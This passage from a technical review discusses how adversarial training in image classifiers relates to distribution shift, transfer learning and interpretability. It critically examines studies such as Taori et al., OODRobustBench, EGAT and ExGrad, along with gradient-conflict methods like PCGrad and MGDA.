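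An experiment on Waterbirds could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train networks of several widths with and without adversarial training, fit a sparse autoencoder of the same design to each, and mask the bird and the background separately to label each dictionary feature as belonging to one or the other. If adversarial training removes mainly bird features from narrow networks but not from wide ones, scarce capacity explains at least part of the reliance on backgrounds. If wide networks lose them too, the training objective is the more likely cause.

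## Comparisons across many trained models

Researchers can isolate a single cause by training new networks, but the expense usually limits them to a few designs. They can cover hundreds by testing existing networks. These comparisons show whether two properties tend to occur together, but seldom why, because the networks also differ in training data, size and training method.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures. Across all of them, the more accurate networks also tended to be more adversarially robust, which seems to contradict a trade-off. But when the researchers matched adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, the adversarially trained group had an accuracy of 74%, compared with 82% for the ordinary group. Under attack, the adversarially trained group kept 52% of its clean accuracy, and the ordinary group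 kept 12%.

Accuracy and adversarial robustness can be positively correlated across a collection of models even if adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the collection may include many networks trained in other ways that improve both. For example, networks pretrained on unlabelled images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet had higher accuracy than ordinary networks (84% against 81%) and kept more of it under attack (0.24 against 0.16).

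The same caution applies to reliance on backgrounds. Across the 326 networks, those that relied less on backgrounds were also more adversarially robust, but in the matched comparison, adversarial training barely changed background reliance (0.94 before, 0.93 after). Such averages can hide differences between attack norms, which mattered in Moayeri and colleagues' twenty-model suite.

### Effective robustness

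A more accurate network usually does better on shifted data too, so a comparison has to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to do this and applied it to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted a line β through the results of 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures from accuracy on the original ones. A network's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

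$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

In the earlier invented example, ordinary networks score 1.2 times their ImageNet accuracy, minus 50 points, on a hard test set. Suppose that an adversarially trained network scores 56% on ImageNet and 20% on the hard set. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score 17.2% on the hard set, so the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +2.8 points. Dividing hard-set accuracy by ImageNet accuracy would hide this advantage, because the result is only 36% for this network but 54% for an ordinary network that scores 76% on ImageNet.

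The adversarially trained network has positive effective robustness, but replacing the ordinary network with it would lower accuracy on the hard set by 21.2 points, from 41.2% to 20.0%. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

They distinguished synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures, from natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures from another source. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to reproduce the original one, the line explained almost all the variation between ordinary networks (r² = 1.00). On ObjectNet, r² was 0.95. Most methods for improving robustness left networks close to the line on these natural shifts. Among the other networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and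 −0.05 with the accuracy drop under adversarial attack.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The largest gain came from a network trained with 300 million additional images, which reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same collection fell slightly below the line.

Adversarial training did help with some natural shifts. The first two rows below are averages over adversarially trained networks. The third row is for one such network, which had the highest effective robustness on that test among networks trained without extra data.

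| Natural shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Neighbouring video frames, YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-R | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

The differences between neighbouring video frames are small, like the changes used in adversarial training. The artistic renditions differ greatly from photographs in texture but often keep the object's outline. Hesse and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the gain on these renditions. They showed networks pictures whose shape and texture indicated different classes, and found that adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 0.29 to 0.72. A preference for shape would help a network recognise a duck in a painting, but it would not help when an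 ordinary photograph shows the duck in a forest.

### Robust accuracy after a shift

Taori and colleagues mainly measured clean accuracy after a natural shift. A developer who expects attacks also needs to know whether a defence still works on the new pictures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) included distribution shifts in its analysis of robust networks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then studied robust accuracy under shift on a much larger scale, with 706 models and 23 shifts in the data. Of these models, 396 were trained against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, 239 against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 56 against l-infinity attacks on ImageNet. The remaining 15 were trained for other attacks or for corruptions.

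The shifts comprise fifteen kinds of corruption and four natural variants of each dataset. For every shift, the researchers measured accuracy on the shifted images before and after attacking them. Their attack's results differed by an average of 0.16 points from those of AutoAttack, a stronger and much slower combination of attacks. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Clean, original pictures | Clean, shifted pictures | Robust, original pictures | Robust, shifted pictures |
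|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corrupted pictures | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Larger Wide ResNet, adversarial training with generated pictures | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

Of the four, CARD-Deck performs best on shifted images when there is no attack, but it is almost useless under attack. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy on the original images showed no evident relation to robust accuracy on the shifted ones.

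Robust accuracy before a shift, however, predicted robust accuracy after it. For most shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation. For example, the larger of the two Wide ResNets has 18.1 points more robust accuracy than the smaller on the original images and 12.8 points more on the shifted ones, a slope of about 0.71. The larger model also loses more points to the shift (26.3 against 21.0), which Li and colleagues describe as greater degradation, but it keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy (63% against 60%).

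If the line through these two networks continued, a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original pictures would reach about 65% on the shifted ones. The full fit of Li and colleagues puts this limit at 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. Both limits are extrapolations, since the most robust networks in their tables reach only about 71% and 60% on the original pictures. The slope also varies greatly between shifts. For fog on ImageNet, a gain of ten points in robust accuracy on the original pictures brings a gain of only about one point on the foggy ones.

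Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness to adversarially attacked images by fitting the line to robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. Adding real training images to a large Wide ResNet raised its robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on the original data and from 35.9% to 42.6% on the shifted data. Its effective robustness rose by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the gain on the shifted data was what the line predicts from the gain on the original data.

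The line describes existing methods and does not prove a limit on new ones. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the models, mostly by varying the architecture and settings of a few related methods. They also excluded the weakest models, leaving 557. As they excluded more of the weaker models, the fit worsened for noise, fog and contrast, so the best networks were the ones that departed from the trend. One network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

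Li and colleagues also tested the networks against six attacks not used in training. Robust accuracy under the training attack predicted robust accuracy under larger perturbations or a different norm fairly well, with r² above 0.7. But for CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, it had almost no relation to robust accuracy under an attack that warps the image.

### Retraining robust networks for new tasks

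In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on one task and retrain it for another. This saves data and computation, because the network has already learned features that the new task may need. One method keeps those features fixed and trains only a new final layer, while another updates every layer.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained against l2 attacks, using both methods on twelve new classification tasks. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but matched or beat the ordinary ones on the new tasks. The figures below are clean accuracies for five of the tasks.

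| New task | Final layer only, ordinary | Final layer only, robust | All layers, ordinary | All layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The robust networks' advantage is large when the features stay fixed and the pictures are small, and mostly disappears when retraining can change every layer. Salman and colleagues chose the best attack budget for each task, so they compared the best of several robust networks with a single ordinary network. They selected the budget and measured the final accuracy in separate runs, which guards against lucky runs. A developer who needs one fixed budget for security reasons may still gain less.

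The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the useful details are. Suppose the class depends on a single pixel whose value differs by δ between the classes. A network trained to ignore changes larger than δ will miss that difference. CIFAR pictures have only 32×32 pixels, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many, so their useful features are coarse.

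To test this, the researchers shrank the pictures in all twelve datasets to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the budget in almost the same way on every dataset as it had on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They don't consider this conclusive, but it agrees with Elimadi's finding that adversarial training drops features with a small signal. It also suggests that a budget large enough to resist serious attacks could harm tasks that depend on fine details, such as telling similar birds apart.

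Among six architectures trained with a budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy still explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer. But within a single architecture, a robust network could have much lower ImageNet accuracy than an ordinary one and still transfer better. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training, yet the robust version reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary one 96.1%.

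These gains are compatible with the greater reliance on backgrounds that Moayeri and colleagues found in networks trained by the same group, because the two studies test different things. In transfer learning, the network is trained on labelled pictures from the new task, and its test pictures come from the same source. If one bird species usually appears over water in both sets, using the water can improve the network's accuracy. Under a distribution shift without retraining, the network has no new labels from which to learn that the water has become misleading.

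Retraining helps with such a shift only if the new data show that the old cue is unreliable. In the Waterbirds test of Moayeri and colleagues, the data used to train the new final layer contained little such evidence. One could connect the two studies by retraining ordinary and robust networks on the same bird photographs, then swapping the backgrounds in the test pictures. Robust networks might have higher accuracy before the swap and lose more of it afterwards.

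Reliance on backgrounds may also depend on how much of the network is retrained. Hesse and colleagues examined networks that had learned their features from unlabelled images. Those with only a new final layer trained on ImageNet relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, scoring 0.88 against 0.93, where a higher score means less reliance. In a separate comparison, networks with every layer retrained scored 0.95 against 0.93 for ordinary networks. The two groups contained different networks, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

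*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that networks that were more vulnerable to attack on ImageNet generally remained so after they were given new final layers for other tasks. One attack reduced the performance of MoCoV3, a network trained without labels, by 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the other tasks. Good accuracy on clean images after transfer is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

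### Comparing how readable models are

These large comparisons do not include scores for explanations. Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of their nine measures because a score depends on the explanation method as well as the network, and suitable methods can vary between designs. They did include B-cos networks, which encourage the weights to align with the input to make the network's decisions easier to interpret. The B-cos networks kept less of their accuracy than matching standard networks under attack (0.02 against 0.07) and on corrupted pictures (0.26 against 0.58), and they relied somewhat more on backgrounds. This is evidence that one design intended to be more interpretable is less robust, but Hesse and colleagues did not measure how much more readable its explanations were.

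Studies that test readability with people cover far fewer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could interpret individual units, and found that few networks differed significantly when synthetic images illustrated what a unit responds to. For some networks, the results with synthetic images poorly predicted the results with natural ones. A ranking by readability can therefore depend on which kind of image is used to illustrate the units.

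*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared human interpretability with ImageNet accuracy in six vision models. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and none was statistically significant. With six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in size to reach the usual significance threshold, so the study could easily miss a real trade-off. Measuring interpretability, accuracy under adversarial attack and accuracy after a background change on the same large set of networks would give more direct evidence about all three goals, but showing causation would still require matched training runs.

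## Trials of combined training objectives

Tests of finished networks show which properties occur together, but not what a single training run could achieve if it optimised for several of them. Most such runs minimise a weighted sum of losses. The optimiser uses only the total, so a step that greatly reduces one loss can increase another. Methods from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, try to prevent this by handling the gradient of each loss separately.

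### Steps that improve both goals

Suppose that one loss has the gradient (1, 0) and another has the gradient (−2, 1). A small step against a direction d lowers each loss in proportion to the inner product of d with that loss's gradient. The unweighted sum of the gradients is (−1, 1), which has inner products of −1 and 3 with the two gradients, so a step against it raises the first loss and lowers the second. The step would lower both losses if the first were weighted between 2 and 2.5 times as heavily as the second. But the gradients change throughout training, and this range changes with them, so fixed weights may soon fall outside it.

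Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad. If two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

In the example, the inner product is −2, so g₁′ is (0.2, 0.4) and g₂′ is (0, 1). Their sum is (0.2, 1.4).

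The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients:

$$d=\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2,\qquad \min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\|d\|^2$$

Here the best α is 0.7, which gives (0.1, 0.3).

| Direction | Vector | Improvement in first loss | Improvement in second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
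| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The vectors have different lengths, so only the signs and the ratios are comparable. MGDA improves both losses at the same rate, while PCGrad improves the second more. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted MGDA to deep networks with an approximation that needs only one backward pass through the network and adds almost no computation. Adversarial training still requires computation to generate the attacks.

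### Where these methods stop

If g₂ is (−2, 0) instead, every small step that lowers one loss raises the other. PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero, and MGDA combines two thirds of g₁ with one third of g₂, which also gives zero, so both methods stop. Descent on the plain sum would continue, lowering the second loss and raising the first.

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, prove the general rule for a version of MGDA that works on separate blocks of parameters. With a single block, the MGDA step is zero exactly when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, and any nonzero MGDA step lowers every loss if it is small enough. Such a method can lead a network towards the Pareto frontier, but moving the frontier requires different data, a different network or different losses.

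*Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) points out that when the losses are not convex, as in deep networks, training may stop at a point off the frontier, just as a flat point of a single loss may not be its minimum. MGDA also assumes exact gradients, which often take too much computation, as *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) notes. PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two convex losses. With more than two losses, its result depends on the order of the projections. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, take this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

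Three training goals can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible. Suppose the gradients of the three losses are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A small step in the direction (−1, −1) lowers the first two losses, a step in the direction (−1, 2) lowers the first and third, and a step in the direction (2, −1) lowers the second and third. No small step lowers all three, because the gradients add up to zero. Experiments that test the goals in pairs could therefore miss a conflict among all three.

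### One objective for attacks and explanations

Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT), which Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, comes closest to a trial of all three goals. It minimises

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{egl}}+L_{\text{reg}}$$

- L_cls is the ordinary classification loss on unaltered pictures.
- L_adv compares each picture with an attacked copy. It penalises differences between the two sets of class probabilities, much as TRADES does, and adds 0.2 times the distance between the two Grad-CAM maps.
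- L_egl penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a target mask.
- L_reg trains the network on blends of two pictures from the same class, penalises a blend's map for differing from the blend of the two maps, and penalises large maps, which favours sparse ones.

The objective contains no loss for distribution shift. Chen and colleagues expect the explanation terms to discourage the model from relying on backgrounds, which should help when the backgrounds change.

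Earlier methods of this kind need people to mark the relevant region. EGAT instead uses a greyscale copy of the picture as its target mask, on the grounds that brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects. The loss is lowest when the map matches the mask at every point. If a dark duck with a brightness of 0.2 swims on bright water with a brightness of 0.9, the loss therefore rewards a map that marks the water and mostly ignores the duck. A white duck on dark water would produce a much better mask.

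Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on two datasets that researchers use to study distribution shift. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs in five classes, drawn from four older collections. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 camera-trap pictures in ten classes, taken at four locations. The abstract reports a 37% improvement in robust accuracy "on OOD [out-of-distribution] benchmark datasets", but this improvement was not measured under a distribution shift, because the training and test pictures in the main comparison come from the same collection or location.

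The researchers evaluated the explanations by removing parts of the image. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only that region remains, so lower is better. Each cell below lists results for ordinary training, EGAT without the mask loss and full EGAT, in that order.

| Collection or location | Robust accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
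|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5 / 97.3 / 98.2 | 0.5 / 3.4 / 9.7 | 38.7 / 23.7 / 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 4.2 / 55.7 / 55.7 | 14.0 / 26.3 / 19.7 | 12.8 / 8.2 / 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 7.0 / 55.2 / 52.2 | 18.6 / 23.5 / 16.4 | 27.2 / 25.2 / 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 13.0 / 47.6 / 45.2 | 18.5 / 24.8 / 25.7 | 18.8 / 19.3 / 29.6 |
| Location 38 | 9.8 / 54.3 / 54.5 | 54.9 / 63.5 / 62.8 | 23.6 / 30.8 / 26.3 |
| Location 43 | 16.4 / 49.6 / 48.3 | 56.4 / 60.5 / 57.0 | 38.4 / 41.9 / 65.5 |
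| Location 46 | 3.6 / 42.8 / 42.4 | 43.4 / 37.7 / 58.4 | 15.0 / 33.1 / 52.1 |
| Location 100 | 12.1 / 62.4 / 55.3 | 54.5 / 59.7 / 86.5 | 26.3 / 43.2 / 51.3 |

Full EGAT is far more robust than ordinary training in every domain, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On LabelMe, clean accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.7%, and the largest fall in any of the eight domains was 1.1 points. The attack budget of 0.02 is moderate, and the networks started from ImageNet weights, so clean accuracy might fall further with a larger budget or training from scratch.

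### What the mask loss contributes

In most domains, EGAT's robust accuracy depends mainly on the adversarial loss. On LabelMe, EGAT without that loss reached only 11.3% robust accuracy. At Location 38, however, the other losses alone raised robust accuracy from 9.8% to 36.2%, more than half of full EGAT's gain. Without the mask loss, robust accuracy matched or exceeded full EGAT's in six of the eight domains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest this version for developers who don't need explanations.

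They argue that the mask loss is worthwhile because it improves the explanations, but their results give little support for that claim. Adding it raised comprehensiveness in four domains and lowered it in the other four. It worsened sufficiency in six, including Location 43, where the score rose from 41.9 to 65.5. Ordinary training had scored 38.4 there, so most of the worsening relative to ordinary training came from the mask loss. The mask loss most clearly improved clean accuracy, which rose by 4.7 points on LabelMe and 2.7 on Location 38.

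Compared with ordinary training, full EGAT has better comprehensiveness in seven domains and worse sufficiency in seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that the maps mark less distinctive parts of the object, such as a cat's paws instead of its face. The network may also have become more sensitive to missing parts. If removing any large region lowers its predicted probability more than before, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rise, even if the maps are no better. Removing random regions of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

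The comparison omits the most obvious baseline, ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD). The seven alternatives are ordinary training, a penalty on input gradients, the attribution penalty from *Robust Attribution Regularization*, and four methods designed for distribution shift or better use of the image. EGAT without the mask loss is not a substitute for the missing baseline, because it keeps the penalty on changes in the Grad-CAM map and all of L_reg. The results therefore do not show that the explanation terms improve on adversarial training alone.

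Chen and colleagues tested EGAT with four attacks: a one-step gradient attack, a version that repeats the step with momentum, PGD, and an attack that uses an image generator to make more natural changes. They did not use AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence. Either could matter because several of EGAT's losses act on gradients inside the network and might cause gradient masking. The Caltech101 results also call for caution, because the ordinary network kept 38.5% accuracy under PGD, while similar attacks usually reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. The five classes may be unusually easy to tell apart, or the attack may be too weak.

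### Results on a new collection

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks on each VLCS collection in turn and tested them on the other three, giving twelve training-test pairs. The collections differ in more than their backgrounds. EGAT was more accurate than ordinary training on eleven of the pairs. It averaged 65.9% accuracy across all twelve, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training and 63.6% for the penalty on input gradients. Among the six methods, it never ranked below third and had the best average rank, 2.17.

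Some of the ranks are unreliable. Two competing methods, DRE and SGDrop, each have three cases where the accuracy is identical after the training and test collections are swapped, which looks like a copying error. For example, SGDrop scores 40.85% when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and the same when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, where ordinary training reaches 73.45%. On the six pairs without such duplicates, EGAT still leads SGDrop slightly, averaging 69.6% against 67.7%.

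The gain over ordinary training could come from the attacks, the blended pictures or the explanation terms, because the researchers did not repeat their ablations on the new collections. They did vary the mask for networks trained on Caltech101. (The caption of that table names another training collection, but its figures match the Caltech101 runs.)

| Version of EGAT | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
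|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale mask | 38.2% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
| Greyscale mask with heavy noise | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| Mask marked by people | 40.2% | 45.4% | 56.8% |
| Greyscale mask, SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM | 40.5% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, enough to hide most of a mask whose values lie between 0 and 1, yet accuracy falls by only 2.9 points on average, so the greyscale mask contributes little. Masks marked by people raise the average by 6.2 points, which is better evidence that guidance about the right region can help under a shift. SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the picture, achieves more than half of that gain without human marking. The penalty on input gradients, which uses no mask, also beats standard EGAT on these three tests, averaging 43.0% against 41.3%.

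All the results under distribution shift are clean accuracies. The researchers did not attack the images from the new datasets or score explanations on them, so the experiment does not show that one network achieves all three goals at the same time. The paper also reports no results for transfer between camera locations in Terra Incognita.

### The theory behind the method

Chen and colleagues support EGAT with a bound on how much a prediction f can change when only the background changes:

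$$\|f(x_{\text{test}})-f(x_{\text{train}})\|\;\le\;\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x_{\text{train}})\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

Here Δ is the change in the background, ∇_bg f is the gradient with respect to the background pixels, and κ limits how quickly the explanation can change with the picture. The first term is small if the network ignores slight changes to the background. The second is small if the network continues to ignore such changes as the background moves further from the training picture. The right-for-the-right-reasons penalty of Ross and colleagues addresses only the first term, so it is sensible to add a penalty for unstable explanations.

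However, the proof treats the explanation as the input gradient, while EGAT trains with Grad-CAM, which depends on activations inside the network. A stable Grad-CAM map does not guarantee a stable input gradient. For example, a network's only activation, which is also its output, could be 1 plus the function 0.0001 sin(100x) from the earlier example. The Grad-CAM score equals this activation, so it hardly changes as x varies, but the input gradient repeatedly reverses sign. The bound requires a κ 100 times as large as the one calculated from the Grad-CAM map.

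Real background changes are also too large for the bound to be useful unless κ is tiny. Suppose the background has 100,000 pixel values and each changes by 0.5. The length of Δ is then about 158, and the second term is 12,500κ. Two lists of class probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.42, so the bound rules out nothing unless κ is below about 0.0001.

Chen and colleagues also claim that EGAT provably gives more stable predictions than ordinary adversarial training, but their bound holds for any network that meets its assumptions, however it was trained. To support the claim, they would have to prove that EGAT produces smaller background gradients or a smaller κ, and they only argue that it should. A second theorem bounds the gap between training and test error, but this bound grows with the sensitivity of both the predictions and the explanations, and it does not show an advantage over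 a loss that leaves explanations out.

### Balancing clean and attacked pictures

Other new methods change how training combines the gradients but pursue fewer goals. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses at each step. If the cosine of the angle between them is above a chosen threshold, the method uses the clean gradient alone, because the two already largely agree. Otherwise, it adds enough of the adversarial gradient to turn the step towards that gradient. This amounts to a weighted sum whose weight depends on how much the two gradients conflict at that step.

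The threshold determines which goal the method sacrifices. If the adversarial gradient is (1, 0) and the clean gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine is −0.6. Adding 1.67 times the adversarial gradient to the clean one gives (1.07, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the adversarial gradient. A step against this vector lowers the adversarial loss and leaves the clean loss unchanged. With a threshold above 0.8, the step would raise the clean loss. Unlike PCGrad and MGDA with two losses, the method can therefore sacrifice one goal even when a step that improves both is available. It includes no loss for distribution shift or explanations.

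Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, stop using the angles between gradients altogether. They compute three gradients at each step: one on clean pictures, one on attacked pictures, and one on attacked pictures after also shifting the network's parameters in a harmful direction. The third comes from an existing method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient and measures how the margin changes on the attacked pictures. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. After undoing the trial steps, it chooses the combination

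$$g=\beta_1g_{\text{clean}}+\beta_2g_{\text{adv}}+\beta_3g_{\text{awp}},\qquad \beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3=1,\quad \|\beta\|_2\le R$$

that should improve the margins most, with extra weight on pictures whose margins are small or negative. The coefficients may be negative, and a larger R allows more extreme values.

The clean coefficient soon became negative in almost every batch of training images. The step could still lower the clean loss, because the other two gradients also pointed partly in the clean direction. In one setting the average coefficients were about −0.33, 0.60 and 0.73. If each of the other gradients had a component of 0.8 along a clean gradient of length 1, the step's component in that direction would be −0.33 + 0.8 × 1.33, or about 0.73, so the clean loss would still fall. In the last 50 of 200 epochs, the step opposed the clean gradient in no batches at R = 0.8 and in 22%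 of them at R = 1.2.

The table gives the results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The attacks have an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.2% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
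| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |

As R increases from 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy under PGD rises by almost three points while accuracy under AutoAttack falls by more than one. A researcher who tested only with PGD would choose a network that is less accurate on clean images and weaker against AutoAttack, the stronger attack. ExGrad measures its margins on images attacked with PGD, so it probably adapts to that attack in particular.

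At R = 0.8, ExGrad's gain over AWP under AutoAttack is within the variation between runs on CIFAR-10. The gain is clearer on CIFAR-100, where ExGrad raised clean accuracy from 54.0% to 57.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.8% to 27.5%. This is good evidence that AWP was not on the frontier on CIFAR-100. But ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP, and Ye and colleagues did not give AWP the extra time. They also chose each network's final checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. They did not test distribution shift or explanations.

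### Choosing among many attacks

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) combines 21 attacks. Three are the usual l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Most of the others search for the worst version of a visible change such as fog, snow, blur or image compression.

To see how the attacks interact, researchers took a network trained against l-infinity attacks, fine-tuned it briefly on one attack at a time, and measured its accuracy under the others. Training on the l1, l2 or l-infinity attack improved robustness to most of the visible changes, but training on most visible changes reduced robustness to those three attacks. The gains and losses summed to −0.355, so fine-tuning on a single attack was slightly harmful overall.

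Their method, called CAS, treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines without knowing which pays best. Each training step uses one attack. An attack's reward rises if its own loss has been falling recently, and also if the losses of other attacks fell over periods in which training used it often. An attack that training has rarely used gets a bonus:

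$$\text{score}_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

R_v is the reward of attack v, N_v is the number of times training has used it, N is the total number of uses across all attacks, and α is a setting that is usually 10. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. The method then picks an attack at random, giving attacks with higher scores a greater chance.

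| Fine-tuning method | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy, house numbers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random attack per step | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| Average of all attacks | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad on all attacks | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |
| CAS | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |

These figures are weighted averages over the attacks. PCGrad and plain averaging use almost the same attacks and training time, so comparing them directly tests whether removing gradient conflict helps. It helps by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. CAS achieves nearly the same robust accuracy as PCGrad in about a twentieth of the time, and has the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. Its advantage over random choice is clear only for the house numbers, because on the other two datasets it is about as large as the variation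 between runs.

The main results cover the same 21 attacks that the networks trained on, so good performance in fog is not evidence of robustness to an unseen shift. None of the attacks replaces an object's background, and the researchers did not measure explanations.

### What a fair trial needs

A convincing trial would train the same network with every combination of three added losses, one each for robustness to attacks, robustness to distribution shift and explanations. That makes eight versions, from ordinary training to all three losses together. Researchers could then tell whether the explanation loss helps when combined with adversarial training, which the EGAT experiments do not show.

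Each version should be trained with the same amount of computation. A ten-step attack adds about ten gradient computations to every update, so ordinary training could make roughly eleven updates in the time adversarial training makes one, or use a larger network. Chen and colleagues report that EGAT adds only 16% to training time, but they are presumably comparing it with another slow method, because EGAT's attacks require a lot of computation.

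The simpler versions also need as much tuning as the new one. Hoang and colleagues found that methods that resolve gradient conflicts beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.6 to 2.9 points on the languages in the training data. When ordinary training also used equal amounts of data from each language, the advantage fell to between 0.8 and 1.8 points. Incidental training choices can matter even more. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added soft labels, which give a little probability to the wrong classes, to a network trained with AugMix, a standard method of altering pictures. The network's accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 3.8% to 44.2%, with almost no change in clean accuracy, though part of this gain may be gradient masking because a one-step attack is weak. If only one version in a trial used soft labels, researchers could easily credit its gain to something else.

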